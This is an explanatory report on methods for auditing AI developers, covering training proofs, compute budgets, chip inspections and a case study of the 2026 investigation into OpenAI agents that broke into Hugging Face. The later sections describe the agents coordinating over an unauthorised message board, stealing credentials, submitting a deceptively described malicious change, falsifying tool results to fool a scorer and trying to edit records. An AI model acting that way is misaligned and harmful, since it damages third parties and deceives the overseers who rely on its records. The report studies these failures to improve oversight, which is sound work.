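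In tests on a single machine with a consumer graphics chip, producing a record took under 0.4 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The platform handles only classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) from tables and images.

AIBoMGen doesn't use enclaves, so everyone has to trust whoever runs the platform. Users can't run their own code on it, because that code could falsify the record. A frontier developer depends on its own training code and is unlikely to upload its data to an outside platform, so the design suits small models better. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, and that enclaves might later let users run their own code. One key currently signs every record, so anyone who stole it could forge them all.

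### Proving a statistic of the dataset

An auditor often needs only one fact about a dataset, such as that medical records make up no more than 5% of it. Property attestation lets the developer prove such a fact without showing the data. The developer labels each example and hashes the example and label together for the Merkle tree. For a dataset of 200,000 examples, it then proves that no more than 10,000 of the committed labels are "medical". The auditor doesn't learn the exact number or which examples have that label.

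Akgül and colleagues built a similar limit into their training proofs, so it applies to the examples the model trained on. Hiding which examples were in each batch added about 6% to the proving time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a more flexible system, ZKAudit. The developer commits to the dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can then ask the developer to compute functions of their choice and prove the results.

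Auditors can also use proofs to check facts about the model. Membership tests, for example, need the model's loss on a suspect document. With the method of Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the weights, the auditor names the document, and the developer proves the loss. The auditor still needs to know the test's false-positive rate.

An enclave can do the same job by reading the whole dataset and signing the statistic. Laminator, another system that Vandendriessche and colleagues review, issues signed "property cards" for models this way. This method avoids the heavy computation of a proof but requires trust in the chip.

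With either technique, the result depends on the labels. If the developer's software labels a hospital letter as "general", the claim may be false even though the labels are counted correctly. An auditor could choose 299 examples at random from the committed list and ask for proof that an agreed classifier gives each one its recorded label. This would expose careless or dishonest labelling, but not the classifier's mistakes.

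Exact totals can also reveal what an individual document says. If an auditor learns that 412 examples mention a rare disease, then repeats the count without one patient's letter and gets 411, the auditor knows that the letter mentions the disease. To prevent this, the auditor and developer should agree on which kinds of question are allowed, or round the answers.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Who sees the data and weights | What the auditor has to trust |
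|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | About as much computing as the part repeated | The auditor | The auditor's own tools, and a tolerance for rounding |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Roughly 40–90 times the original computing for a model's answers; an estimated 500,000 times for a full training run | Nobody outside the developer | The cryptography, and the software that turns the claim into equations |
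| Trusted hardware | 3–6% extra in one fine-tuning test; no figure for a frontier run | Nobody outside the developer, if the enclave holds | The chip maker's keys and software, and the physical security of the machine |

An auditor who can work on the developer's machines will learn most about training from re-execution, since proofs require too much computation and enclaves have hardly been tried at that scale. Enclaves are useful for statistics about data the developer refuses to show. Zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to claims that many people want to check for themselves, such as which model answers a public service's customers. Anyone can check the same proof years later without access to the company.

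### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof or attestation ties a result to inputs that the developer committed to, but those inputs may be false. A developer can label every document "licensed", and a proof that all the documents carry that label will be valid even if no publisher granted a license. The developer can also have another model paraphrase a newspaper's articles and then truthfully prove that the dataset contains none of the originals. Vandendriessche and colleagues admit that AIBoMGen will sign for a deliberately poisoned dataset if the files have the right format.

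A proof of fine-tuning begins with an existing model, so it shows nothing about the data used to train that model. If a developer trained the base model on stolen books and then fine-tuned it on 200,000 licensed examples, every step of the proof could still be valid.

A proof about one training run also doesn't rule out other runs. A developer could train one model on licensed text and another on everything it could find, prove every step of the first, and sell access to the second. An auditor can catch this swap by requiring proofs that the public service's answers come from the same committed weights as the training proof. Those proofs would not reveal a second model that the developer uses only internally. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that when only the developer makes the commitments, it can invent a consistent set for a computation that never ran. They therefore want an outside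 device to record the traffic between the developer's machines.

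## Checking the records against outside measurements

A company that supplies both records being compared can alter both. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has hidden a training run, and then finds that its job list and training logs agree. An honest company's records might agree 99% of the time. A company hiding a run would delete it from both records, so its records might still agree 95% of the time. The match lowers the auditor's estimate only from 10% to 9.6%.

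The auditor next asks the company's cloud provider how many chip-hours it billed, and that figure also matches the company's records. An honest company's records might match the bill 95% of the time. A dishonest company can't edit the bill and has to explain every chip-hour on it, so its records might match only 20% of the time. This second match lowers the estimated chance that the company is dishonest to about 2%.

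### Ranking outside sources by independence

The most independent measurements come from the auditor's own instruments, such as a power meter the auditor installs and reads, or customer accounts the auditor opens to plant test events. The company can't change the readings, but it can avoid the instrument, for example by running chips in a building the meter doesn't cover.

The next source is the company's counterparties, which keep records for their own purposes. A cloud provider, for example, counts chip-hours so that it can bill for them. But a provider that owns shares in the developer may not want to embarrass it, and a customer who is suing the developer may exaggerate. The auditor should also find out where a counterparty's figures came from. For an independent token count, the auditor can use the customer's own count of the tokens it received, since a count on the developer's invoice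 only repeats the developer's figure.

Public traces include files in open repositories, edits to websites and package uploads. Anyone can examine them, but it may be hard to prove who left them, and the website's owner can delete them. An auditor who finds such a trace should copy it immediately and give someone else the copy's hash.

### A computing budget

A computing budget compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work its records describe. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the chips can supply

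10,000 × 7,776,000 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip. The example therefore assumes 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips do useful arithmetic at 40% of that speed.

The company declares one large training run, of a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The run therefore needs about

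6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is only 20% of what the chips could supply. The other 80% would be enough for almost four more runs of the same size, so the auditor has to find out where it went. The 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, which the company might account for like this:

| Use | Chip-hours | Share | Company's record | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
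| Declared run | 4.4 million | 20% | Training log, checkpoints | Auditor's re-run of sampled segments |
| Answering customers | 7.3 million | 34% | Usage logs | Customers' own token counts |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 3.5 million | 16% | Job scheduler's history | Cloud provider's usage data |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 3.0 million | 14% | Attempts, rewards, checkpoints | Cloud provider's usage data |
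| Idle or broken chips | 1.9 million | 9% | Maintenance log | Power meter |
| Unexplained | 1.5 million | 7% | None | None |

At the assumed speed, the unexplained 7% is enough to train a second model of 70 billion weights on about five trillion tokens. But the gap depends heavily on utilisation. If the chips in the declared run averaged only 3 × 10^14 operations a second each, the run took 5.8 million chip-hours instead of 4.4 million, and the gap almost disappears. If they averaged 5 × 10^14, the run took 3.5 million chip-hours, and the gap grows to 2.4 million, enough to train a hidden model with about two-thirds as much computing as the declared run. An auditor who knows utilisation only to within this range can't tell whether there was a hidden run.

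The auditor can narrow the range by timing the training steps. With 16 million tokens in a batch, each step takes about 6.7 × 10^18 operations. On 2,000 chips, a step should last 8.4 seconds at the assumed speed and 11.2 seconds at the lower speed. The training log records how long each step took, and the auditor can check those times with a stopwatch when the company repeats a segment on the same number and type of chips.

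The chip-hours recorded for serving customers are harder to check. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to process a token without training on it. If the auditor estimates from customers' counts that the company processed 20 trillion tokens, this would take 1.9 million chip-hours at the training speed, not the 7.3 million recorded. The difference may be innocent, because chips serving customers spend much of their time waiting for requests or for data from memory. But a company could easily hide two million chip-hours of training in this row. The auditor should measure how many tokens a chip delivers under normal traffic rather than accept the company's estimate.

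A budget also covers only the chips the auditor knows about. The company could rent another 5,000 from a second provider and not disclose them, so the chip count should come from sellers' delivery records and cloud contracts. OpenAI's assessors can't start a budget unless OpenAI shares records of how it divides its computing power.

### Shavit's plan for recording weights on chips

Shavit proposed a more direct way to find hidden training, in which the chips keep evidence of the models they trained. The plan is for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs, at home or under an international agreement. It assumes that a company will break the rules only if it can still appear to follow them. It works as follows:

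1. At random moments, firmware (a chip's built-in software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The company stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash of it, or sends the hash to a server that the inspectors trust.
2. For every run, the company keeps a training transcript.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
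4. For each hash, the company produces the matching weights and the transcript of the run that they came from.
5. The two sides test the transcript by repeating parts of the training on a cluster of chips that both trust and that has no connection to any network. The inspectors then check whether the run broke a rule.

The snapshots have to be taken at random moments because a company that knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each one. One chip may hold only a small part of the model, but even that part contains millions or billions of weights. Shavit thinks it would be very hard to invent a different training history that ends in exactly those weights. The chip could make this harder still by recording a hash of the data and settings before training begins, when nobody knows what the weights will become.

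The register depends on following each chip from the factory to its owner. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 that could make sufficiently advanced chips. Governments would watch production, make each holder responsible for chips that go missing, and update the register after every resale.

### How many chips to inspect

The number of inspections depends on what share of the chips a hidden run uses, q, and how likely each of these chips is to have taken a snapshot. With f snapshots a day on average, a chip has a chance of 1 − e^(−f × d) of taking at least one in d days. If the run and the inspection period both last d days, a chance p of catching the run requires

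inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × d)))

Shavit works with one snapshot every ten days, a 30-day period and a 90% chance of detection. A run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations in 30 days would need at least 3,819 H100s. For an owner of 100,000 chips, q is 3.8%, and 95% of the chips in the run would hold a snapshot. The formula gives about 62 inspections every 30 days, or roughly 760 a year, close to the 771 in Shavit's own table:

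| Size of run | Operations | Inspections a year, owner of 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, one trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit also estimates that finding a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming there are ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

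These figures apply to a rule that bans runs above a certain size, and they guarantee detection only for runs at least twice that size. A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, since the company could have stopped before reaching the limit. Checking whether a company declared all its runs is easier, because any snapshot that fits no declared run is evidence of an undeclared one. In the budget above, a hidden run as large as the declared one would use about 2,000 of the 10,000 chips for the whole 90 days, and almost all of those 2,000 would hold a snapshot from it. Inspecting 14 chips would give a 96% chance of finding such a snapshot.

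### What the plan assumes

Shavit deliberately makes some pessimistic assumptions, such as that hidden runs use every chip at peak speed. A real run at 40% utilisation would need two and a half times as many chips, so it would take fewer inspections to catch.

The plan also makes other assumptions that favour the inspectors. Shavit acknowledges that anyone with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its protections, so the plan relies on tampering leaving damage that inspectors can see. Firmware also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until it can, some chips have to be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the rest. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Several companies could also split a training run so that each uses only a small share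 of its chips.

The largest gap is in step 5. In 2023 nobody had a provably secure way to confirm that a transcript was the original one, and the test that Choi and colleagues tried on GPT-2 only partly solves this problem. Shavit presents the plan as a high-level design rather than a finished system. To carry it out, an auditor also needs the chipmaker to write and sign the firmware.

### Measuring power, traffic and location

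The simplest instrument that works without new firmware is a power meter. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle. If all 10,000 chips were busy for 90 days, they would use about 30 gigawatt-hours. If the company did only the declared run and left the other chips idle, the total would be about 13 gigawatt-hours. A reading of 28 would disprove a claim that most of the chips were idle.

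Power meters are ordinary equipment, so an auditor with access to the site or the electricity bills can use this method now. Working out what busy chips were doing is more uncertain. Customer traffic usually falls at night, while a long training run draws fairly steady power until it crashes or pauses, so the auditor can compare dips in the power readings with crashes in the training log. A company could obscure the pattern by giving chips pointless work or by training at night on chips that serve customers during the day.

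A network tap copies or measures the traffic on a cable. In a common form of training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and combine their updates after every step. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, an update is 140 gigabytes, while a 500-token answer to a customer is a few kilobytes. Heavy bursts of traffic every few seconds therefore suggest training, though a large model that answers customers from several machines also generates a lot of traffic between them. Training would be harder to spot if the developer combined updates less often.

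Taps can also tie a company's commitments to computations that actually took place, which is why Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want one for their sampled proofs of training. That design has not been built yet.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to respond. The auditor's server sends a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The check could support Shavit's register by showing that a chip hasn't left the country. With a server inside the data centre, an auditor could also ask all 10,000 chips to respond at once to confirm how many there are. Both checks work only on chips with a certified signing key, and anyone who copied a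 key could respond in place of a chip that is somewhere else. Neither check shows what a chip computed.

Because each measurement has a weakness, proposals for international agreements combine several. Shavit's plan combines firmware, transcripts and supply-chain tracking, since rival governments may not trust each other's companies or chipmakers. If three checks each miss a hidden run 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three miss it less than 3% of the time. But if all three start from the same list of data centres, they will all miss a run in a building that isn't on the list. Brundage and colleagues' two highest assurance levels depend on this kind of accounting, which they still considered technically hard in January 2026.

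### Hugging Face's account beside OpenAI's

When something goes wrong outside the developer's systems, the affected company may have the best independent record. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies published accounts of the same events.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it or which model they used. A detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. By then Hugging Face was working with OpenAI, which contributed to the timeline, according to Fortune (2026). The disclosure is therefore stronger evidence on any point that both cover. It mentions more than 17,000 recorded events, close to the 17,613 actions counted in *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face's replay page for the timeline.

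The companies connected their investigations on 20 July by matching details that each had found separately. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service. By the time OpenAI reported them, Hugging Face had already replaced two in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. An unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to match on all three details. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, likewise reports that OpenAI learned of its role when it found that the credentials no longer worked.

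| Point | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Malicious datasets that exploited two flaws in data processing | The same route, with each technique described |
| Period | 9 July, 02:28 UTC, to 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Break-in from 11 to 13 July; preparations from 8 July |
| Attacker | Unknown on 16 July | Mainly an internal research model; GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role |
| Extent | Several internal clusters | Code run on 41 production workers; four private code repositories downloaded |
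| Customer content | Five datasets | Rows and files from private datasets |
| Discovery | Automated monitoring, before 16 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The accounts agree on the main events, including how the agents got in, stole credentials and spread to other clusters. They initially differed on one of the two flaws, which Hugging Face's first disclosure described as a way to run code and OpenAI describes as a way to read files from a server. Hugging Face's later timeline, as summarised in Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, agrees with OpenAI. A victim's early account can therefore be imprecise even when it is independent.

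The start times also differ. The replay page begins at 02:28 on 9 July in a third-party sandbox, the rented environment from which the agents launched their attack. In OpenAI's table, agents shared instructions at 03:32 for breaking into that environment and first ran code there at 08:30. Hugging Face may have counted every attempt, and OpenAI may have counted only confirmed successes. An auditor could test this by matching the two records entry by entry between 02:28 and 08:30.

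Those early entries are also less independent than the rest. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs and from agent logs it recovered from the rented environment. The agents controlled that environment, so they could have changed or deleted the logs there. They had less control over Hugging Face's own logs, but an auditor would want to know which of those the agents could reach once they had administrator access.

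Only Hugging Face could check how far the damage went. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage from the company's timeline, which says that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests they were trying to solve. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches. OpenAI's report is consistent with this. It describes agents copying a 16-megabyte archive and a 731-megabyte file from one of the same tests. But OpenAI's records show only what its agents did in the transcripts it found. Ruling out access to other customers' data required a search of Hugging Face's own systems, and an auditor without access to those systems has to trust the company's account of the result.

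Hugging Face couldn't see why the agents attacked or how they had coordinated. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and messages, which METR and Redwood Research also examined.

Neither company controlled some of the evidence. SC Media's article describes a threat-intelligence team that copied 510 files from two public repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen data. The agents uploaded the files between 17:01 on 11 July and 01:38 on 12 July. These times fit OpenAI's table, in which agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 and collected stolen credentials from a public dataset at 17:58. The files cover less than nine hours of an attack that lasted about 108 hours, so they support the two companies' accounts only for that period.

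The companies could also agree with each other and still have missed something. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, later found signs of earlier probing. He said that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI's report mentions that day, but describes only an agent using one exposed credential to look for a file. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller had found. Researchers who reviewed the evidence agreed that it looked like probing but found no sign it had led to a break-in.

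Hugging Face's timeline starts on 9 July, so comparing it with OpenAI's report could not have exposed a gap in May. An auditor should ask an affected company to search its logs for the developer's known accounts, credentials and network addresses over several months, not just the days of the incident.

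## Reading agent transcripts: the investigation of OpenAI's records in 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine some of the reasoning and messages of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Their 91-page report describes their checks in unusual detail, including some that went wrong, so that other auditors can learn from them.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the cybersecurity test ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, found one another through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

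### The terms of the investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They would answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
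5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions were similar to ones in a proposal METR had just published for investigating such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR wanted investigators to read transcripts, talk to staff and find out whether training could have contributed to the misconduct. The agreement with OpenAI allowed transcripts and interviews but excluded training, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, and how well OpenAI had investigated the incident.

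The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which better matches the transcripts the researchers read, since almost all of them date from 7 July or later.

The researchers made three two-day visits to OpenAI's offices. They had planned only the first, and OpenAI invited them back for the other two. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves but could ask for datasets. They also couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. This meant they couldn't change one detail of the model's task to see whether it still misbehaved, so they had to infer motives from what the agents had written.

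METR took no payment. OpenAI did give the researchers free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, the researchers' private report included over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

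### Tracing messages to their authors

The researchers worked with two sets of records from OpenAI. The first was a copy of the message board, made on 20 July. Its about 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of transcripts, each covering one agent's run.

With both the board's messages and the transcripts, the researchers could test whether the transcripts were complete. A complete set should show an agent posting every message on the board, so they could pick messages at random and look for the transcript in which an agent posted each one.

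On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then, on request, about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The researchers wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the data were. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of records, but offered to continue with the existing ones if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue, saying the broader set would take substantial additional time to assemble.

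During the second visit, the researchers sampled 100 messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They searched their roughly 285 transcripts for each message's author and found only three of the 15. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and found six. The first search had missed at least half of the authors in the transcripts, which is a good reason to search twice before concluding that a record is missing.

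A sample of 15 is also small. Finding three authors is consistent with coverage from about 4% to 48%, and finding six with coverage from 16% to 68%. OpenAI repeated the test with a sample of 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of these to an author. Random variation in a sample of 300 is about five percentage points either way. OpenAI estimated coverage at roughly 30% after allowing for authors that its search had missed.

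OpenAI had thus selected transcripts for signs of the attack and still missed the writers of about 70% of the messages about it. The researchers could find this out only because they had the board, since nothing in the 285 transcripts would have revealed it. Although the figure was embarrassing for OpenAI, the company reported it and offered a third visit with more data.

For that visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's name followed by the two letters agents put at the start of their messages. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, including some the researchers already had, and brought their total to about 1,300. An outsider can work out what such a rule will miss much more easily than what a long list of suspicious words will miss.

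The researchers then sampled another 100 messages and told an AI agent to search every transcript for each author, trying new methods when a search failed. Wijk and colleagues list these outcomes:

| Outcome | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found a likely author, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the author, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
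| Found a likely author, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent that probably wrote a script that posted the message | 1 |
| Found no author | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, but the sample had 100 messages. The report's text gives 93 exact matches and six more messages with a known or likely author, which leaves one with no identified author. The researchers may have counted one message twice, because one of the three messages that came after the end of a transcript was also produced by a script.

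### What the final sample supports

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. A reader can check this with the same reasoning as for traced events, allowing for one miss instead of none. If f is the share of messages whose authors are absent from the transcripts, the chance of at most one miss in 100 is

(1 − f)^100 + 100 × f × (1 − f)^99

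This probability falls to 5% when f is about 4.7%, so the sample supports coverage of at least about 95%, at 95% confidence. The best estimate is 99%, but "well over 95%" slightly overstates what the sample supports. If the extra row contains a second miss, the lower bound drops to about 94%.

If only the 93 exact matches count, the estimate is 93%, and the sample rules out anything below about 87%. These figures cover authors, not everything they did. The researchers estimated that their transcripts contained a bit over 90% of board activity. Some of the missing activity was lost to resets, which returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript.

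The researchers also estimated the loss from resets separately, at first calculating it as 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the board. The researchers considered this too high and settled on 3–4% of the agents' activity, which fits the message test, but OpenAI redacted their reasons for lowering the estimate. Readers can therefore check the 93 matches against the stated conclusion, but not the reduction from 7.5% to 3–4%.

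The test also gives more weight to agents that posted often. Suppose 100 agents were missing from the transcripts and each had posted five messages. Their 500 messages would be 0.8% of the roughly 63,000 that weren't files. A sample of 100 would probably contain one of these messages or none, which matches the actual result. To find out how many agents are missing, an auditor should instead sample from a list of the names on the board, although agents sometimes changed their names.

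The test doesn't cover agents that never posted on this board. Agents also communicated through other parts of the package server and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on that server, which Wijk and colleagues found plausible but didn't examine carefully. They also scanned the transcripts for other channels and concluded that these probably carried a small minority of the relevant messages. But the scan could find only channels that appear in transcripts, and OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts because they mentioned the main board, so the sample can't be used to measure how much agents wrote elsewhere. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had run a message board on a German wiki, which OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose.

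### Falsified tool results

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the researchers noticed no sign that it had. But even an unredacted transcript can contain false information, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (just over 7%) included tool results that the agents had falsified.

The researchers nearly missed the falsified results, which their earlier search for deception hadn't picked up. They found some while following up on that search's findings, then searched specifically for tampering on their third visit. That search also missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, so the count of 96 is a minimum.

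All the falsified results the researchers found were small, obvious tests. The agents wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The researchers saw no case in which an agent used falsified results throughout a run to hide its conduct from people, and they think they would have seen some intermediate attempts if agents had progressed to that stage. This argument is reasonable, but the researchers concede that a sufficiently skilful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript.

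The number of agents interested in tampering is less certain than the number that succeeded. The main search found clear interest in at least 20% of the agents. Earlier searches used looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of deceiving the scorer, and found about 50%. Auditors who publish such percentages should therefore also publish their criteria.

Hashing the transcripts would not have exposed the 96, because the results were already false when the software recorded them. An auditor would need a second record of what each tool returned, kept on a machine the agents couldn't alter.

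The researchers also looked for agents that had changed earlier entries. Many agents had tried, but the researchers found none that had succeeded by 13 July. They also saw failed attempts to edit or delete messages on the board. By 19 July, however, agents had gained administrator rights over a group of OpenAI's machines, including the one that ran the board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, partly because the agents had little reason to, but can't rule it out. If an outsider had received a hash of the board's contents on 13 July, the researchers could have tested whether anyone changed those messages later.

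### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. Without them, the researchers couldn't tell which agent had an idea first or compare an agent's actions with events on the board.

Agents often saw the real time while they worked, for instance when they ran a command that displays the date. The researchers collected these times and estimated the times in between by counting steps. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120. Step 106 is 30% of the way between them, so the method dates it to 14:03. The estimate will be poor if the steps took very different amounts of time. If step 101 was a nine-minute wait, the agent would have reached step 106 shortly after 14:09.

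To test the method, the researchers hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn, estimated it from the others, and compared the estimate with the hidden time. The median error was 12 seconds, 90% of the errors were no more than about a minute, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. Almost 300 estimates were off by more than five minutes, the worst by about nine hours.

This test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together, so hiding one usually leaves another nearby. The method is less accurate in long stretches without a known time and near the start or end of a transcript, where the researchers warn that some estimates may be off by hours.

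They therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The agent had seen the time at ten of these actions, and those times were correct to within a few seconds. The other ten actions fell between known times, and their estimated times were correct to within a few minutes. This evidence is more independent than the test on 139,000 known times, but ten actions are too few to reveal uncommon errors. Even if a quarter of all such estimates were less accurate than this, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

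These errors affect the account of who did what first. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool results before the agent whose method the others adopted. The researchers suggest that the earlier agents may not have publicised their methods well, or that the estimated times may be wrong. Another falsification seemed to come before the board existed, but the researchers now think it was misdated, put in the wrong order, or not a falsification. An auditor should state the order of two events only if the gap between them is larger than the likely error in their times.

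A developer can avoid most of this work by timestamping every action in the transcript. A timestamp takes about eight bytes, so a transcript with 10,000 actions would grow by only about 80 kilobytes.

### Using AI agents to read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, and many had millions of tokens. A person who reads 20,000 tokens an hour would need 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens, and about a century of full-time work to read 1,300 of that length. A model could process the same text in about ten minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest speed OpenAI allowed the researchers.

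Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The researchers ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a person. For each section of a transcript, the model listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote summaries. The researchers read some of these summaries and checked selected passages against the transcripts.

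The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers had little time to read the results of several searches. They also found serious errors:

- An agent making an early chart left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting people returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
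- A separate reconstruction of the board's messages produced about 110,000, compared with just over 70,000 messages and files in the direct count. It probably included many messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

Such errors affect some findings more than others. A person can check a model's report that an agent posted a particular message by opening the transcript at that point, but would have to read all the transcripts to be sure that no agent tried to warn anyone. The 93 traced messages are therefore much stronger evidence than the failure to find sophisticated concealment. The estimate of 700 attackers also comes from one of these searches, so it is less certain than the number of transcripts that contain the board's name.

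The model's judgement was also a problem. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description. The agent that analysed the transcript did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had another agent review the case, and it said that the first analysis might have overstated the seriousness, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

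GPT-5.6 Sol, which analyzed the transcripts, had also taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. A model that accepted other agents' excuses during the attack may accept them again when it reads the transcripts. It could also deliberately mislead investigators to protect the other agents. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but acknowledge that they might have missed some. This weakens their finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people, because a model protecting the agents would report the same thing.

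An auditor could reduce this risk by having a model from another developer read the same transcripts and comparing the results. Both models can still miss the same problems, so the auditor should also measure how much each one misses. For example, the auditor could insert 59 falsified tool results into copies of honest transcripts. If a model finds all 59, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 5% of similar cases. The test doesn't cover falsifications that are harder to spot than the inserted ones. People should also read a random sample of the passages that the models classified as harmless.

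According to Willison, Hugging Face first tried to analyze logs with models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the forensic work. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own machines, which helped it work out what had happened. METR and Redwood had a similar problem until OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters. Auditors who expect to read records of an attack should arrange for a suitable model in advance. If the model has open weights, they can run it themselves and avoid sharing confidential logs with a second AI company.

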